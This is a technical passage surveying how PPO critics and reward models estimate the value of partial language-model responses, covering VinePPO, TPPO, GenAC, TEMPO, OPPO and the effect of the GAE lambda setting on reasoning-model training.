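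The correlation of 0.81 between partial and final scores in *InCo-DPO* appears to pool responses to many prompts. For PPO, only the correlation among responses to the same prompt matters, because the policy chooses between continuations of the same prompt. Call this correlation w. If half the variance in both scores lies between prompts, and the prompt averages match perfectly, the pooled correlation is 0.5 + 0.5w, so a pooled value of 0.81 gives w = 0.62.

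Short responses raise the correlation further. A response of fewer than 100 tokens is identical to its first 100 tokens, so its two scores match exactly, and these responses form a straight line in the *InCo-DPO* plot. If they made up a fifth of the data, w for the longer responses would be about 0.53. If scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.53 would still put two responses in the right order about two thirds of the time, which is well above what Nikulkov found for most models. Mixed prompts and short responses therefore explain only part of the gap.

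Prefix length explains why the correlation rises in Quamar and colleagues' study. After three blocks, the reward model has seen 96 of at most 128 tokens, so the partial and final texts are nearly the same. The correlation would rise even with a perfect predictor. For the true value V, the correlation with the final score R is

$$\text{corr}(V, R) = \sqrt{\text{Var}(V)/\text{Var}(R)}$$

If the first block settled 26% of the variance, perfect predictions after that block would give a correlation of 0.51. A low early correlation can mean either that the reward model is poor or that the outcome is still open, and these studies can't distinguish the two.

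Where the software reads the score may matter more. Nikulkov reads the output at the middle token, which standard training never uses. DeBERTa reads a whole text at once and produces its score at a fixed position, so the score for a truncated response still comes from an output that training has shaped. Something similar happens with other reward models if the software adds an end marker to the truncated text. The score then instead measures how good the response would be if it stopped there. Scoring every prefix this way would also require a separate evaluation for each one, whereas a critic produces all its predictions in one pass.

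Some evidence fits this interpretation. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to compare partial responses. Reward models agreed with these judges on more than 65% of pairs at every prefix length, more often than they agreed with the preferences between whole responses. The reward models' scores for partial responses therefore seem to contain information about the quality of the text so far, although the language-model judges may share the reward models' biases.

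Examples from Qiu and colleagues are less consistent. In an answer about variance, the score fell by 6.13 at a sentence ending "you can use the following formula:", where stopping would leave the answer incomplete. But in an answer about Python, the word "Example:" raised the score by 3.05, even though stopping there would also leave the answer incomplete. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) also found that an ordinary reward model's ability to separate correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems varied erratically as more of the solution was shown. A model trained with an added goal-based objective improved more steadily.

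The positive results therefore show that some reward models can usefully score truncated text, especially near the end of the response, but not that their raw output at every token can replace a critic's prediction.

### Training every token to predict the final score

Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling, combines the ordinary loss with the two penalties from the previous section. If $r_k$ is the output at token k and $r_K$ the output at the last token, the penalties for one response are

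$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, so training treats the bracketed number as a constant. The penalties therefore pull intermediate outputs towards the final score without directly pulling the final score towards them. Nikulkov gives lookahead a weight of 0.01 and smoothness a weight of 0.1, and applies both penalties to the chosen and rejected responses.

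The lookahead penalty is a squared error, so the output that minimises it at each prefix is the average of the possible final scores, as it is for a critic.

The smoothness penalty gives the same result, working back one token at a time. The output just before the end is trained towards the average of the possible final scores, the output before that towards the average of those averages, and so on back to the start. If two next tokens are equally likely and lead to expected scores of 4 and 0, the output before them should be 2. Without the stop-gradient, each output would settle halfway between the previous output and the expected next one. If the previous output were 0 and the expected next one 2, it would settle at 1, so the effect of an important token would spread over its neighbours.

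The lookahead penalty is the same as training a critic on the full return (λ = 1), and the smoothness penalty is the same as training it on its next prediction (λ = 0). The target, however, is the reward model's own final score, so any error in that score passes to the scores of earlier tokens.

In *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) had used a similar idea to classify text as it arrives, such as a film review read word by word. A well-calibrated classifier's current prediction should equal the average of its possible next predictions, and they based a training loss on this condition. The loss improved accuracy on both partial and complete texts in four benchmark datasets. Nikulkov adapted the method to reward models, with λ = 0.95, as one of two methods for comparison. The other is the implicit process reward model, which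 derives token scores from ratios of two language models' token probabilities.

| Base model | Standard | Temporal consistency | Implicit process reward | Nikulkov's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 75.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 64.5% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 86.3% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
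| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | – | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 71.7% | 79.8% | 84.7% |

The table shows accuracy at the middle token. Nikulkov's abstract describes an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but the model that reached 88.9% started from 60.1%. The gain is still large, and accuracy at the last token stays within 0.6 points of the standard model's for every base model. Implicit process rewards do better at the middle token on three of the four smallest Qwen3 models, but their accuracy on complete responses is 6 to 11 points lower than the standard model's.

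Too large a weight can reduce accuracy, because a model that gave every text the same score would make both penalties zero. With the lookahead penalty alone, at a weight of 0.01, the Llama model reached 77.9% accuracy at the middle token and kept 92.7% at the last. At a weight of 1, its accuracy at the last token fell to 72.8%.

In one example, Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored a response that had 10 in place of 8. The standard model's score fluctuated throughout. With the new training, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers 13, 21 and 34. If a critic behaved this way, even a one-step residual would penalise the incorrect token. In a second example, the score fell when the response continued to an eleventh number.

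### Where the scores still fall short

Nikulkov tested whether the reward model's scores on partial responses equal the expected final score, and found that they do only approximately. If they matched exactly, the final score minus the current score would be uncorrelated with the current score. The measured correlation was positive, so high scores on partial responses should on average be higher and low ones lower.

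In the same test, early outputs underestimated chosen responses and overestimated rejected ones. This is weaker evidence of a fault. Even a perfect predictor would show this pattern, because nobody can know from the opening which response the judge will choose.

The score also often jumps sharply at the end-of-sequence token. Nikulkov considers this natural, since a response can still add correct or wrong information until it ends. That explanation works when the ending is uncertain, but when the policy is almost sure to stop, the expected final score just before the end should already be close to the actual one.

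The predictions also depend on the training data. A Llama model trained with the new method on Skywork reached 84.6% accuracy at the middle token on Skywork pairs, but one trained on HH-RLHF reached 66.5% on the same pairs. Accuracy at the last token was lower by a similar amount, 73.4% compared with 92.1%, so the intermediate scores were no more sensitive to the training data than the final ones.

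ProcessBench is a harder test, in which a model must identify the first wrong step in a step-by-step mathematics solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Nikulkov's method on mathematics data labelled only by final answers had an average F1 of 44.9, slightly ahead of the best implicit process reward model at 43.2. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which learned from step labels, averaged 78.3.

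Size does not explain most of this gap, because the 7-billion-parameter version of the step-labelled model scored 73.5. A more likely cause is that an expected final score is an imperfect guide to correctness, because it may hardly change after a mistake that the solver usually corrects. Subject matter also has a large effect. When Nikulkov trained the same kind of model on the general Skywork data, its average fell to 23.7.

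Xie and colleagues found a different problem with making partial scores match final ones. They trained reward models on truncated pairs of responses, which raised agreement with the whole-response preferences to about 65% for 50-token prefixes. Their full method also used a second reward model to discard pairs whose prefixes it ranked opposite to the whole-response preference. Without that filter, text generated under the reward model's guidance became repetitive, as in a scrambled egg recipe that included the instruction "Stir stir stir."

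### One network as both reward model and critic

If every output predicts the final score, the reward model can also serve as PPO's critic. Nikulkov tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. One version used the frozen reward model as the critic, and another trained a small set of extra weights on top of it (LoRA). The KL penalty went into the loss instead of the reward, because a reward model's expected final score doesn't include future penalties.

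| | Standard PPO | LoRA critic | Frozen critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory per GPU | 75.1 GB | 54.9 GB | 54.8 GB |
| Time per training step | 66.4 s | 67.7 s | 54.1 s |

The frozen critic reduced peak memory by 27% and step time by 19%. LoRA saved as much memory but did not reduce step time, which Nikulkov attributes partly to an inefficient implementation.

Nikulkov had Gemini 3 Pro compare pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini rated the response from the model trained with the LoRA critic better in 33.7% of cases and the response from the standard one better in 34.3%; the rest were ties or depended on the order. This comparison did not include the frozen critic, which produced the time savings. The evidence for the frozen critic's quality is that the policy trained with it reached similar scores from a separate reward model while drifting 26%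 less from its starting point.

The new critic also made useful predictions from the first step, whereas a standard critic initialised from an ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Freezing the policy for 25 steps to let the standard critic train first gave worse results, because the policy learned nothing from those batches.

All these runs used λ = 1, so the matching quality shows only that the new outputs work as a baseline. The runs did not test whether the outputs are accurate enough for a lower λ, where PPO would rely on the differences between outputs.

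## Measurements of critics against repeated sampling

A language model can restart from any prefix, so there is a direct test of a critic's predictions. The tester takes an unfinished response, has the policy complete it K times, and averages the final rewards. The average is a Monte Carlo estimate of V, the quantity the critic should predict. With a pass-or-fail reward and a true success rate p, its standard error is

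$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$$

| Continuations | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.95 | Standard error of the difference between two prefixes, both at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.167 | 0.073 | 0.236 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.054 | 0.177 |
| 32 | 0.088 | 0.039 | 0.125 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.044 |

A single token in a 2,500-token response typically has an advantage of at most 0.01, far below the noise in the last column. Researchers therefore compare prefixes a sentence or several hundred tokens apart.

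### Level, ranking and change

A critic's accuracy in level is how close its prediction at a prefix is to V. Its accuracy in ranking is how well it orders possible next steps from the same prefix. Its accuracy in change is how well changes in its predictions along one response match changes in V.

A critic can have one of these properties without the others. A constant offset in its predictions makes only their level wrong. A critic that predicts the prompt's average success rate at every prefix may have a fairly good level and a fairly good explained variance, which training logs often report, but it can't rank the prefixes of responses to the same prompt.

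At λ = 1, PPO uses the critic only to reduce noise, so the critic's predictions need only be roughly right. If a prediction differs from the true probability of success p by e, the average squared advantage is p(1 − p) + e². At p = 0.5, this is 0.25 for a perfect critic, 0.29 for one that is off by 0.2, and 0.50 for one that always predicts zero. The critic that is off by 0.2 therefore still removes most of the noise that a perfect critic would remove.

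At λ = 0, the average gradient depends on the differences between the critic's predictions after each candidate token. The critic must therefore rank the tokens correctly and estimate the gaps between their values accurately.

For intermediate values of λ, the bias formula requires the critic's ranking of continuations to hold over the span that λ covers, which is a few dozen tokens at λ = 0.95. A training batch rarely contains several continuations of the same prefix, so the change in value as text is added is easier to measure than the ranking. The true change in value equals the advantage of the added text.

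### Sampled continuations in place of the critic

In *VinePPO* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues tested critics on mathematics. They trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They tuned PPO first, trying values of λ from 0.95 to 1, and found that 1 worked best. They then split responses into reasoning steps and sampled 256 continuations after each step as a reference.

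For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to about 65%. The critic often gave high values to prefixes that almost never led to a right answer, and low values to prefixes that usually did.

The 65% figure probably overstates the critic's accuracy on prefixes whose outcome is still uncertain, where accuracy matters most. Kazemnejad and colleagues scored averages of only nine continuations in the same way, and 70% to 90% of these were within 0.05. But an average of nine outcomes is a multiple of one ninth, so it cannot come within 0.05 of 0.5. Many of the estimates within 0.05 must therefore be for prefixes whose outcome was nearly settled. Such prefixes are common, since most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success.

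The critic did worse at ranking possible next steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from a given prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that level for much of training, then improved slightly. Noise in the reference cannot explain the low accuracy by itself, because the nine-sample averages usually identified the best step. Ties may have raised the accuracy of those averages, though, because both the averages and the reference equal 1 after any step from which the policy always succeeds.

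The critic's error also grew as the response went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorisation in early steps, which resemble the training data, but that later prefixes are less familiar. This is a problem for intermediate values of λ, which rely on the critic being more accurate later in the response.

Their method, VinePPO, drops the critic and uses sampling during training. At the start of each step, the policy writes nine extra continuations, which serve only to estimate V. The advantage of a step is the difference between the estimates after it and before it:

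$$\hat A = \hat V_{MC}(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V_{MC}(s_{\text{before}})$$

Every token in the step gets this advantage, which is the λ = 0 estimate computed over steps, with values estimated by sampling instead of predicted by a critic. The gradient is unbiased even with one continuation, because the value estimate after the step averages to each token's Q and the value estimate before the step does not depend on those tokens. With nine continuations and success rates near 0.5, the advantage has a standard error of 0.24, about half the standard deviation of a single outcome at λ = 1.

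VinePPO scored higher than PPO with both models on both datasets, by a wider margin on MATH. In tests with the smaller model, nine continuations worked better than three, and three better than one. Each iteration of VinePPO was slower, but it needed so few gradient steps compared with PPO that it took less time overall.

| Model | Slowdown per iteration | Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | Reduction in time to reach it |
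|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | up to 5× | 9× | 3.0× |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | up to 2× | 2.8× | 1.5× |

VinePPO also saved up to 112 GB of memory for the larger model, because there was no critic to store or train.

The responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. Longer responses contain more prefixes to test, and each continuation is also longer, so the number of sampled tokens grows with the square of the length. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that VinePPO would need 4.3 times as much computation per iteration as PPO for responses averaging 2,048 tokens, with four continuations from each segment of about 120 tokens. By the same formula, nine continuations per segment would need about nine times as much computation as PPO.

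### Whether predictions move in the right direction

Wang and colleagues tested accuracy in change on responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO on mathematics and took measurements at five checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 training prompts. They sampled 128 continuations from each of nine evenly spaced positions in every response, from 10% to 90% of its length. They then checked whether the critic's prediction and the sampled value moved in the same direction between neighbouring positions. Testing both PPO and their own method took 5.9 million continuations.

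In one example, a response to a trigonometry problem correctly states that sin² x = 0 when a = 0, and then claims that the only solution is x = 0. After this claim, the sampled value falls by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rises by 0.036. The fall is equivalent to 127 fewer successes in 128 continuations, so sampling noise cannot explain it. In a counting problem, the correct step "Choose 2 of the remaining 4" raises the sampled value by 0.430, but the critic's prediction falls.

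Across all the responses, the critic matched the sampled direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, so the match rate did not improve with more training.

### A critic that adds up evidence

An ordinary critic computes its prediction for each prefix separately. Wang and colleagues propose tracking-value PPO (TPPO), in which each prediction builds on the one before. It starts from the Bayes' rule identity described earlier. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each token adds its own term to the log-odds of success:

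$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

The TPPO critic outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, adds up all the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

Training compares each $\hat V_t$ with the final outcome R through cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no result. Because an output affects every later prediction, its gradient collects all their errors:

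$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_\phi(s_i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat V_t - R\big)$$

If the predictions in a successful four-token response were 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, the new critic's gradients would be −0.55, −0.43, −0.33 and −0.15. With an ordinary critic and the same loss, they would be −0.13, −0.10, −0.18 and −0.15. The new critic needs no extra labels or sampling, but nothing guarantees that its outputs match the true log-ratios.

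To compare critics fairly, Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained three critics on it. The table shows how often each critic matched the sampled direction.

| Critic | All non-zero changes | Changes larger than one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The cumulative form therefore adds 2.0 points, or 2.8 with the stricter filter. The 95% confidence intervals of the last two critics overlap slightly in both columns.

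The gains were much larger in full training runs. With eight responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 34.6% over seven mathematics tests with PPO, 35.4% with GRPO and 41.6% with TPPO, a gain of 7.0 points over PPO. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 37.5% with PPO, 38.5% with GRPO and 45.9% with TPPO, a gain of 8.4 points over PPO. On Llama 3.2 3B, TPPO was 3.6 points ahead of PPO and less than a point ahead of GRPO.

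### How far noise lowers the agreement

Errors in the sampled values pull the measured agreement towards 50%. If the critic has the right direction with probability a, the sampled values have it with probability r, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$0.5 + 2(a - 0.5)(r - 0.5)$$

A critic that is right 60% of the time would score only 55% if r were 0.75.

The stricter filter removes some of this noise, but it is fairly loose. A change from no successes in 128 continuations to two passes at 1.4 standard errors, although chance often produces such a change. If r is 0.8 among the changes that pass, the measured accuracies of 53.9% and 51.2% correspond to true accuracies of 56.6% and 52.0%. Noise could therefore lower a critic's measured accuracy by several points, but at this r it could not reduce a good critic's measured accuracy to chance level.

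Independent noise also cannot push agreement below 50%, so the 45.91% needs another explanation. This figure is based on 1,991 intervals and would be 3.6 standard errors below chance if they were independent, but they come from 512 responses to 64 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. One possible explanation is drift, because a critic whose predictions rise steadily along every response will score below 50% if most of the true changes are falls. The selection of intervals also changed. Sampled values differed between neighbouring positions in 67.5% of intervals at the first checkpoint but only 48.6% at the last, so the agreement figures for the two checkpoints describe different kinds of prefix.

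### Why a small gain in accuracy goes with a large gain in results

All the main TPPO runs used λ = 1, where better predictions can help only by reducing the noise in individual updates. These reductions may be small but add up over hundreds of updates. The gap between the two critics also widened when each trained with its own policy. Over the last four checkpoints, the TPPO critic's lead in direction was 3.9 to 6.8 points, compared with 2.0 on the frozen policy.

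Wang and colleagues also report a much larger improvement, in the sign of the advantage. They computed each advantage twice, once with the critic's prediction and once with the sampled value, and checked whether the signs agreed. Over the same four checkpoints, TPPO's agreement was 15 to 20 points higher than PPO's. Most of this improvement probably has little to do with the critic's accuracy, so it probably isn't the missing explanation. At λ = 1 the advantage is R minus the prediction. TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, so the advantage is positive after a success and negative after a failure, whatever the critic predicts. The sampled advantage has the same sign unless all 128 continuations have the same outcome as the original response, in which case it is zero and counts as a disagreement. TPPO's agreement is therefore the share of prefixes with at least one continuation whose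 outcome differs from that of the original response.

The counts of intervals in which the sampled value changed at all give a rough check, because a settled outcome produces no change.

| Update step | TPPO's lead in advantage sign (points) | TPPO's lead in share of intervals with any sampled change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
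| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

The two columns nearly match, so the large gain seems to reflect a difference between the policies. Partway through a response, more of the TPPO policy's outcomes are still uncertain. This fits the training runs, where the policy's choices lost randomness more slowly and gradients were smaller. Uncertain outcomes give training something to learn from, since every true advantage is zero once the result is certain. TPPO may therefore work largely by keeping training stable.

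The critic's outputs are consistent with this. After the first position, they have a standard deviation of about 0.002. At that size, moving a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 1,000 tokens that all change it in the same direction. This critic can follow slow trends but will usually miss a sudden collapse like the one in the trigonometry example. Its first output is also close to zero, with very little spread. If that spread is across prompts, the critic starts near 0.49 for both easy and hard problems, which makes it a poor baseline for the opening tokens.

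The loss function matters too. An ordinary critic trained with cross-entropy beat standard PPO but not TPPO, while the cumulative critic trained with squared error deteriorated early in training. On responses to problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, TPPO's predictions were also closer to the sampled values at every position, so the improvement went beyond direction.

### Critics that reason before they predict

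Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary critics fail partly because they must produce a value in one pass through the network. Complexity theory suggests that a transformer of fixed depth, however large, cannot compute some value functions in one pass, but could if it wrote out intermediate steps. The theory concerns specially constructed problems and doesn't establish that the same limit applies to ordinary mathematics, but their experiments support the idea. They trained ordinary critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a frozen policy, ten times at each size, and found that larger critics were hardly more accurate and that results varied sharply between runs.

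Their alternative, generative actor-critic (GenAC), uses a language model as the critic. For each segment of about 120 tokens, it writes a short analysis, about 300 tokens on average, and then rates the chance of success with a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward. The critic first learns to imitate analyses written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its rating divided by 10. As with an ordinary critic's squared error, the best answer is the true success rate.

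GPT-5 was a weak critic, probably because it had not been trained on this policy's results. Given the same instructions, it had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

The generative critic's squared error was 0.053, against 0.067 for an ordinary critic on the same kind of problems, so their estimates were typically off by about 0.23 and 0.26. Noise in the reference values, each estimated from only 16 continuations, can account for up to 0.016 of each squared error. The gap was wider on unfamiliar problems from AIME 2024, where the generative critic's squared error was 0.025 and the ordinary critic's was 0.052.

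For ranking, Shan and colleagues sampled up to eight candidate segments for each of 1,024 problems, with 32 continuations per candidate as the reference.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic picks the best | Generative critic picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Relative to chance, the ordinary critic improves as candidates are added, from 1.2 times the guessing rate with two to 1.6 times with eight, although Shan and colleagues describe it as falling quickly towards chance. It also does better than the critic in the VinePPO experiments. That critic had to follow a changing policy, while this one trained on a fixed policy until its error stopped falling.

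GenAC's gain in training was modest. Its single run averaged 51.9% over six mathematics tests, while three runs of PPO with an ordinary critic, pretrained with Yuan and colleagues' recipe, averaged 50.9%, and the best of them reached 51.2%. Each GenAC iteration took 2.1 times as much computation as one of PPO's. The small gain is plausible because these runs also used λ = 1. At prefixes with an even chance of success, reducing the critic's squared error from 0.067 to 0.053 then lowers the average squared advantage by only about 4%. Better ranking would matter more at a lower λ.

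Comparing the GenAC and TPPO experiments suggests that TPPO's large gain is partly due to a weak PPO baseline. Both experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base, eight responses per prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens in training.

| Test | PPO, Wang and colleagues | TPPO, Wang and colleagues | PPO with a pretrained critic, Shan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
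| AIME 2025 | 12.5% | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 42.0% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| Minerva | 40.8% | 49.8% | 43.0% |

An ordinary but well-initialised critic matched or beat TPPO on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, and was close behind on AIME 2025. The comparison is rough because the training problems and evaluation settings differed.

### Values from responses that share an opening

GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, and some of them begin with the same tokens. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* introduces TEMPO, a method that arranges these responses as a tree and estimates V at each prefix as the average reward of all the responses that pass through it. This gives prefix values without a critic or extra sampling. The advantage of a token in response i is

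$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The value changes only where responses part, so every other token gets the usual GRPO advantage.

Suppose two of four responses open with "Let" and both succeed, while the other two open with "First" and only one succeeds. The average reward is 0.75, and the estimated value is 1 after "Let" and 0.5 after "First". Before division by the standard deviation, the correction is therefore +0.25 for "Let" and −0.25 for "First". When the two "First" responses diverge, the value rises from 0.5 to 1 in the one that succeeds and falls to 0 in the other. Once a response no longer shares all its preceding tokens with another, its estimated value equals its own outcome, so later tokens get no correction.

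The estimates are therefore noisiest where they matter most. At an even chance of success, an average of two outcomes has a standard error of 0.35. A harmless choice of wording can also receive the whole correction just because the responses diverged there. Long responses to the same prompt may diverge within a few sentences, so later mistakes get no token-level signal. Methods such as TreeRL and TreeRPO deliberately branch during generation so that more responses share later prefixes, but this requires a special sampling procedure.

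TEMPO still scored higher than GRPO and PPO after training. With Qwen3-4B, it reached 91.0% on MATH, compared with 87.6% for GRPO and 87.4% for PPO, and 79.2% on MedQA, a set of medical questions, compared with 76.1% for GRPO and 72.0% for PPO. The total training time was about the same.

### Values from the known answer

Li and colleagues' method, OPPO, also tracks the log-odds of success, but without training a critic. After the policy has written a response, a language model computes the probability of each token twice, once with only the prompt and once with the correct answer added to the prompt. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the evidence from that token. The scoring model can be the policy itself, which adds one forward pass per response, or a larger frozen model.

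If k of the G responses in a group are right, the starting value is (k + 1)/(G + 2), which is 0.4 for three out of eight. If conditioning on the answer makes the first token twice as likely, the log-odds rise from −0.41 to 0.29 and the value from 0.40 to 0.57, so the token's advantage is +0.17. Each later token updates the value in the same way, and the change in log-odds from any one token is limited to between −3 and 3.

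This relies on two approximations. OPPO conditions on the correct answer instead of on success, and it uses the token's ordinary probability instead of its probability in failed responses. The algebra example shows the effect of the second approximation. The minus sign makes up 31% of successful continuations and 20% of all continuations, a ratio of 1.55, but the true ratio between its shares of successful and failed continuations is 6.5. OPPO would therefore raise the value from 0.58 to only 0.68. The advantage would be +0.10 instead of +0.32, which is the right sign but about a third of the correct size. Multiplying the value by 1.55 would have given the exact answer of 0.90, but with imperfect probabilities a product can exceed 1, while log-odds always give a valid probability.

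Errors also build up along the response. The advantages in a response should sum to the outcome minus the starting value. On 200 responses to MATH-500 problems, Li and colleagues found that the actual sum was further from this total when the response was longer or the answer was wrong.

OPPO nevertheless helped most on long responses. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as both policy and scorer, its accuracy on MATH-500 responses of more than 1,024 tokens was 62.8%, compared with 52.0% for GRPO. On responses of up to 256 tokens, the two were within a percentage point of each other. Using Qwen3-32B as the scorer raised overall accuracy on AIME 2024 from 49.5% to 51.3%.

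These results depend on a safeguard in OPPO, which keeps only the size of each estimated advantage and takes the sign from the response's outcome relative to its group. OPPO therefore cannot penalise a bad token in a correct response. When Li and colleagues took the sign from the estimates too, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 49.5% to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%, and the reward began to decline after about 150 steps.

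## Training runs that change lambda

Recommended values of λ depend mainly on where the reward comes from. The usual choice for training on preferences is 0.95, which Yuan and colleagues list as a common practice. When a checker supplies the reward, many developers now choose 1. Guidance for OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, recommends λ = 1 for rule-based rewards because it reduces bias from the critic, and *SPPO* (2026) describes γ = λ = 1 as standard for reasoning tasks with sparse rewards.

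Libraries set different defaults for λ. In NVIDIA's NeMo RL, λ is 0.95 for both the policy's advantages and the critic's targets, although the example configuration trains on mathematics with a maximum response length of 14,336 tokens. The library supports separate values for the policy and the critic, and a value that rises with response length, but leaves both options off. The default recipe that Qi and colleagues took from verl, another open-source library, in June 2026 uses 1 for both. Switching libraries can therefore change the critic's role from supplying almost all of the learning signal for most tokens to serving only as a baseline.

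### Open-Reasoner-Zero compares 0.95 with 1

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied PPO directly to Qwen2.5 base models, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else, and no KL penalty. At λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. At λ = 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. On a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, λ = 1 without a KL term again gave the steadiest curves. Lowering γ below 1 made responses shorter and limited final performance. With λ and γ both at 1, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 36.0% on AIME 2025.

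The critic in these runs started with random weights in its final layer and had no training before the policy began to change, although it took 12 gradient steps per batch to the policy's one. Poor early predictions only add noise at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.95 they supply nearly all of the advantage for every token more than about 100 from the end. The comparison is therefore good evidence against using 0.95 with a critic that starts untrained, but it is only weak evidence about how 0.95 works with a good one.

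It is also unclear whether only the policy's λ changed. Hu and colleagues write the critic's loss using the full return, whatever λ is. But if their code built the critic's targets from the same λ as the advantages, as is common, the run at 0.95 also gave the critic worse targets.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on a few dozen examples of the required format, then trained it on competition mathematics. With λ = 0.95 and a critic initialised from a reward model, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy on AIME also fell. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

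They found that the starting critic gave lower values to earlier prefixes, a bias it inherited from the reward model. These values imply that the response gets better with every token, whatever the policy writes. If they rise by 0.001 per token, for example, GAE at λ = 0.95 adds about 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02 to the advantage of any token far from the end. A bonus that is the same whichever token the policy picks would do no harm on average. In their measurements, however, the bonus was largest for the earliest tokens, and they conclude that this led the policy to write less. A critic that undervalues unfinished responses can also shorten them more directly, by making stopping look better than continuing.

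Their first remedy is to pretrain the critic. They freeze the policy, let it generate responses, and train the critic on the full returns. The critic's error falls quickly at first, which they interpret as its predictions reaching the right range, and then more slowly as it learns which tokens are worth more. The second phase affects how well the policy performs. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, policies whose critics had 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% on AIME. They suspect that the critic with 150 steps had begun to overfit.

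Their second remedy uses a separate λ for each network. The critic's targets use λ = 1, so that the final reward reaches every prefix undiminished, while the policy's advantage estimates still use λ = 0.95. They argue that squared-error training works well with noisy targets, whereas noise slows the policy's learning. They call the two remedies together value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used to compute the policy's advantages without adding bias. But their derivation removes only the prediction at the current prefix, which is a baseline. The predictions at later prefixes stay in the formula. Giving the critic a different λ adds no bias of its own, but errors in those later predictions still bias the gradient when the policy's λ is below 1.

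They kept the critic's λ at 1 and tried four values for the policy's λ to find the best one. The table gives percentages on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and scores on programming problems from CodeForces.

| Test | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, at least one of 32 attempts | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
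| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
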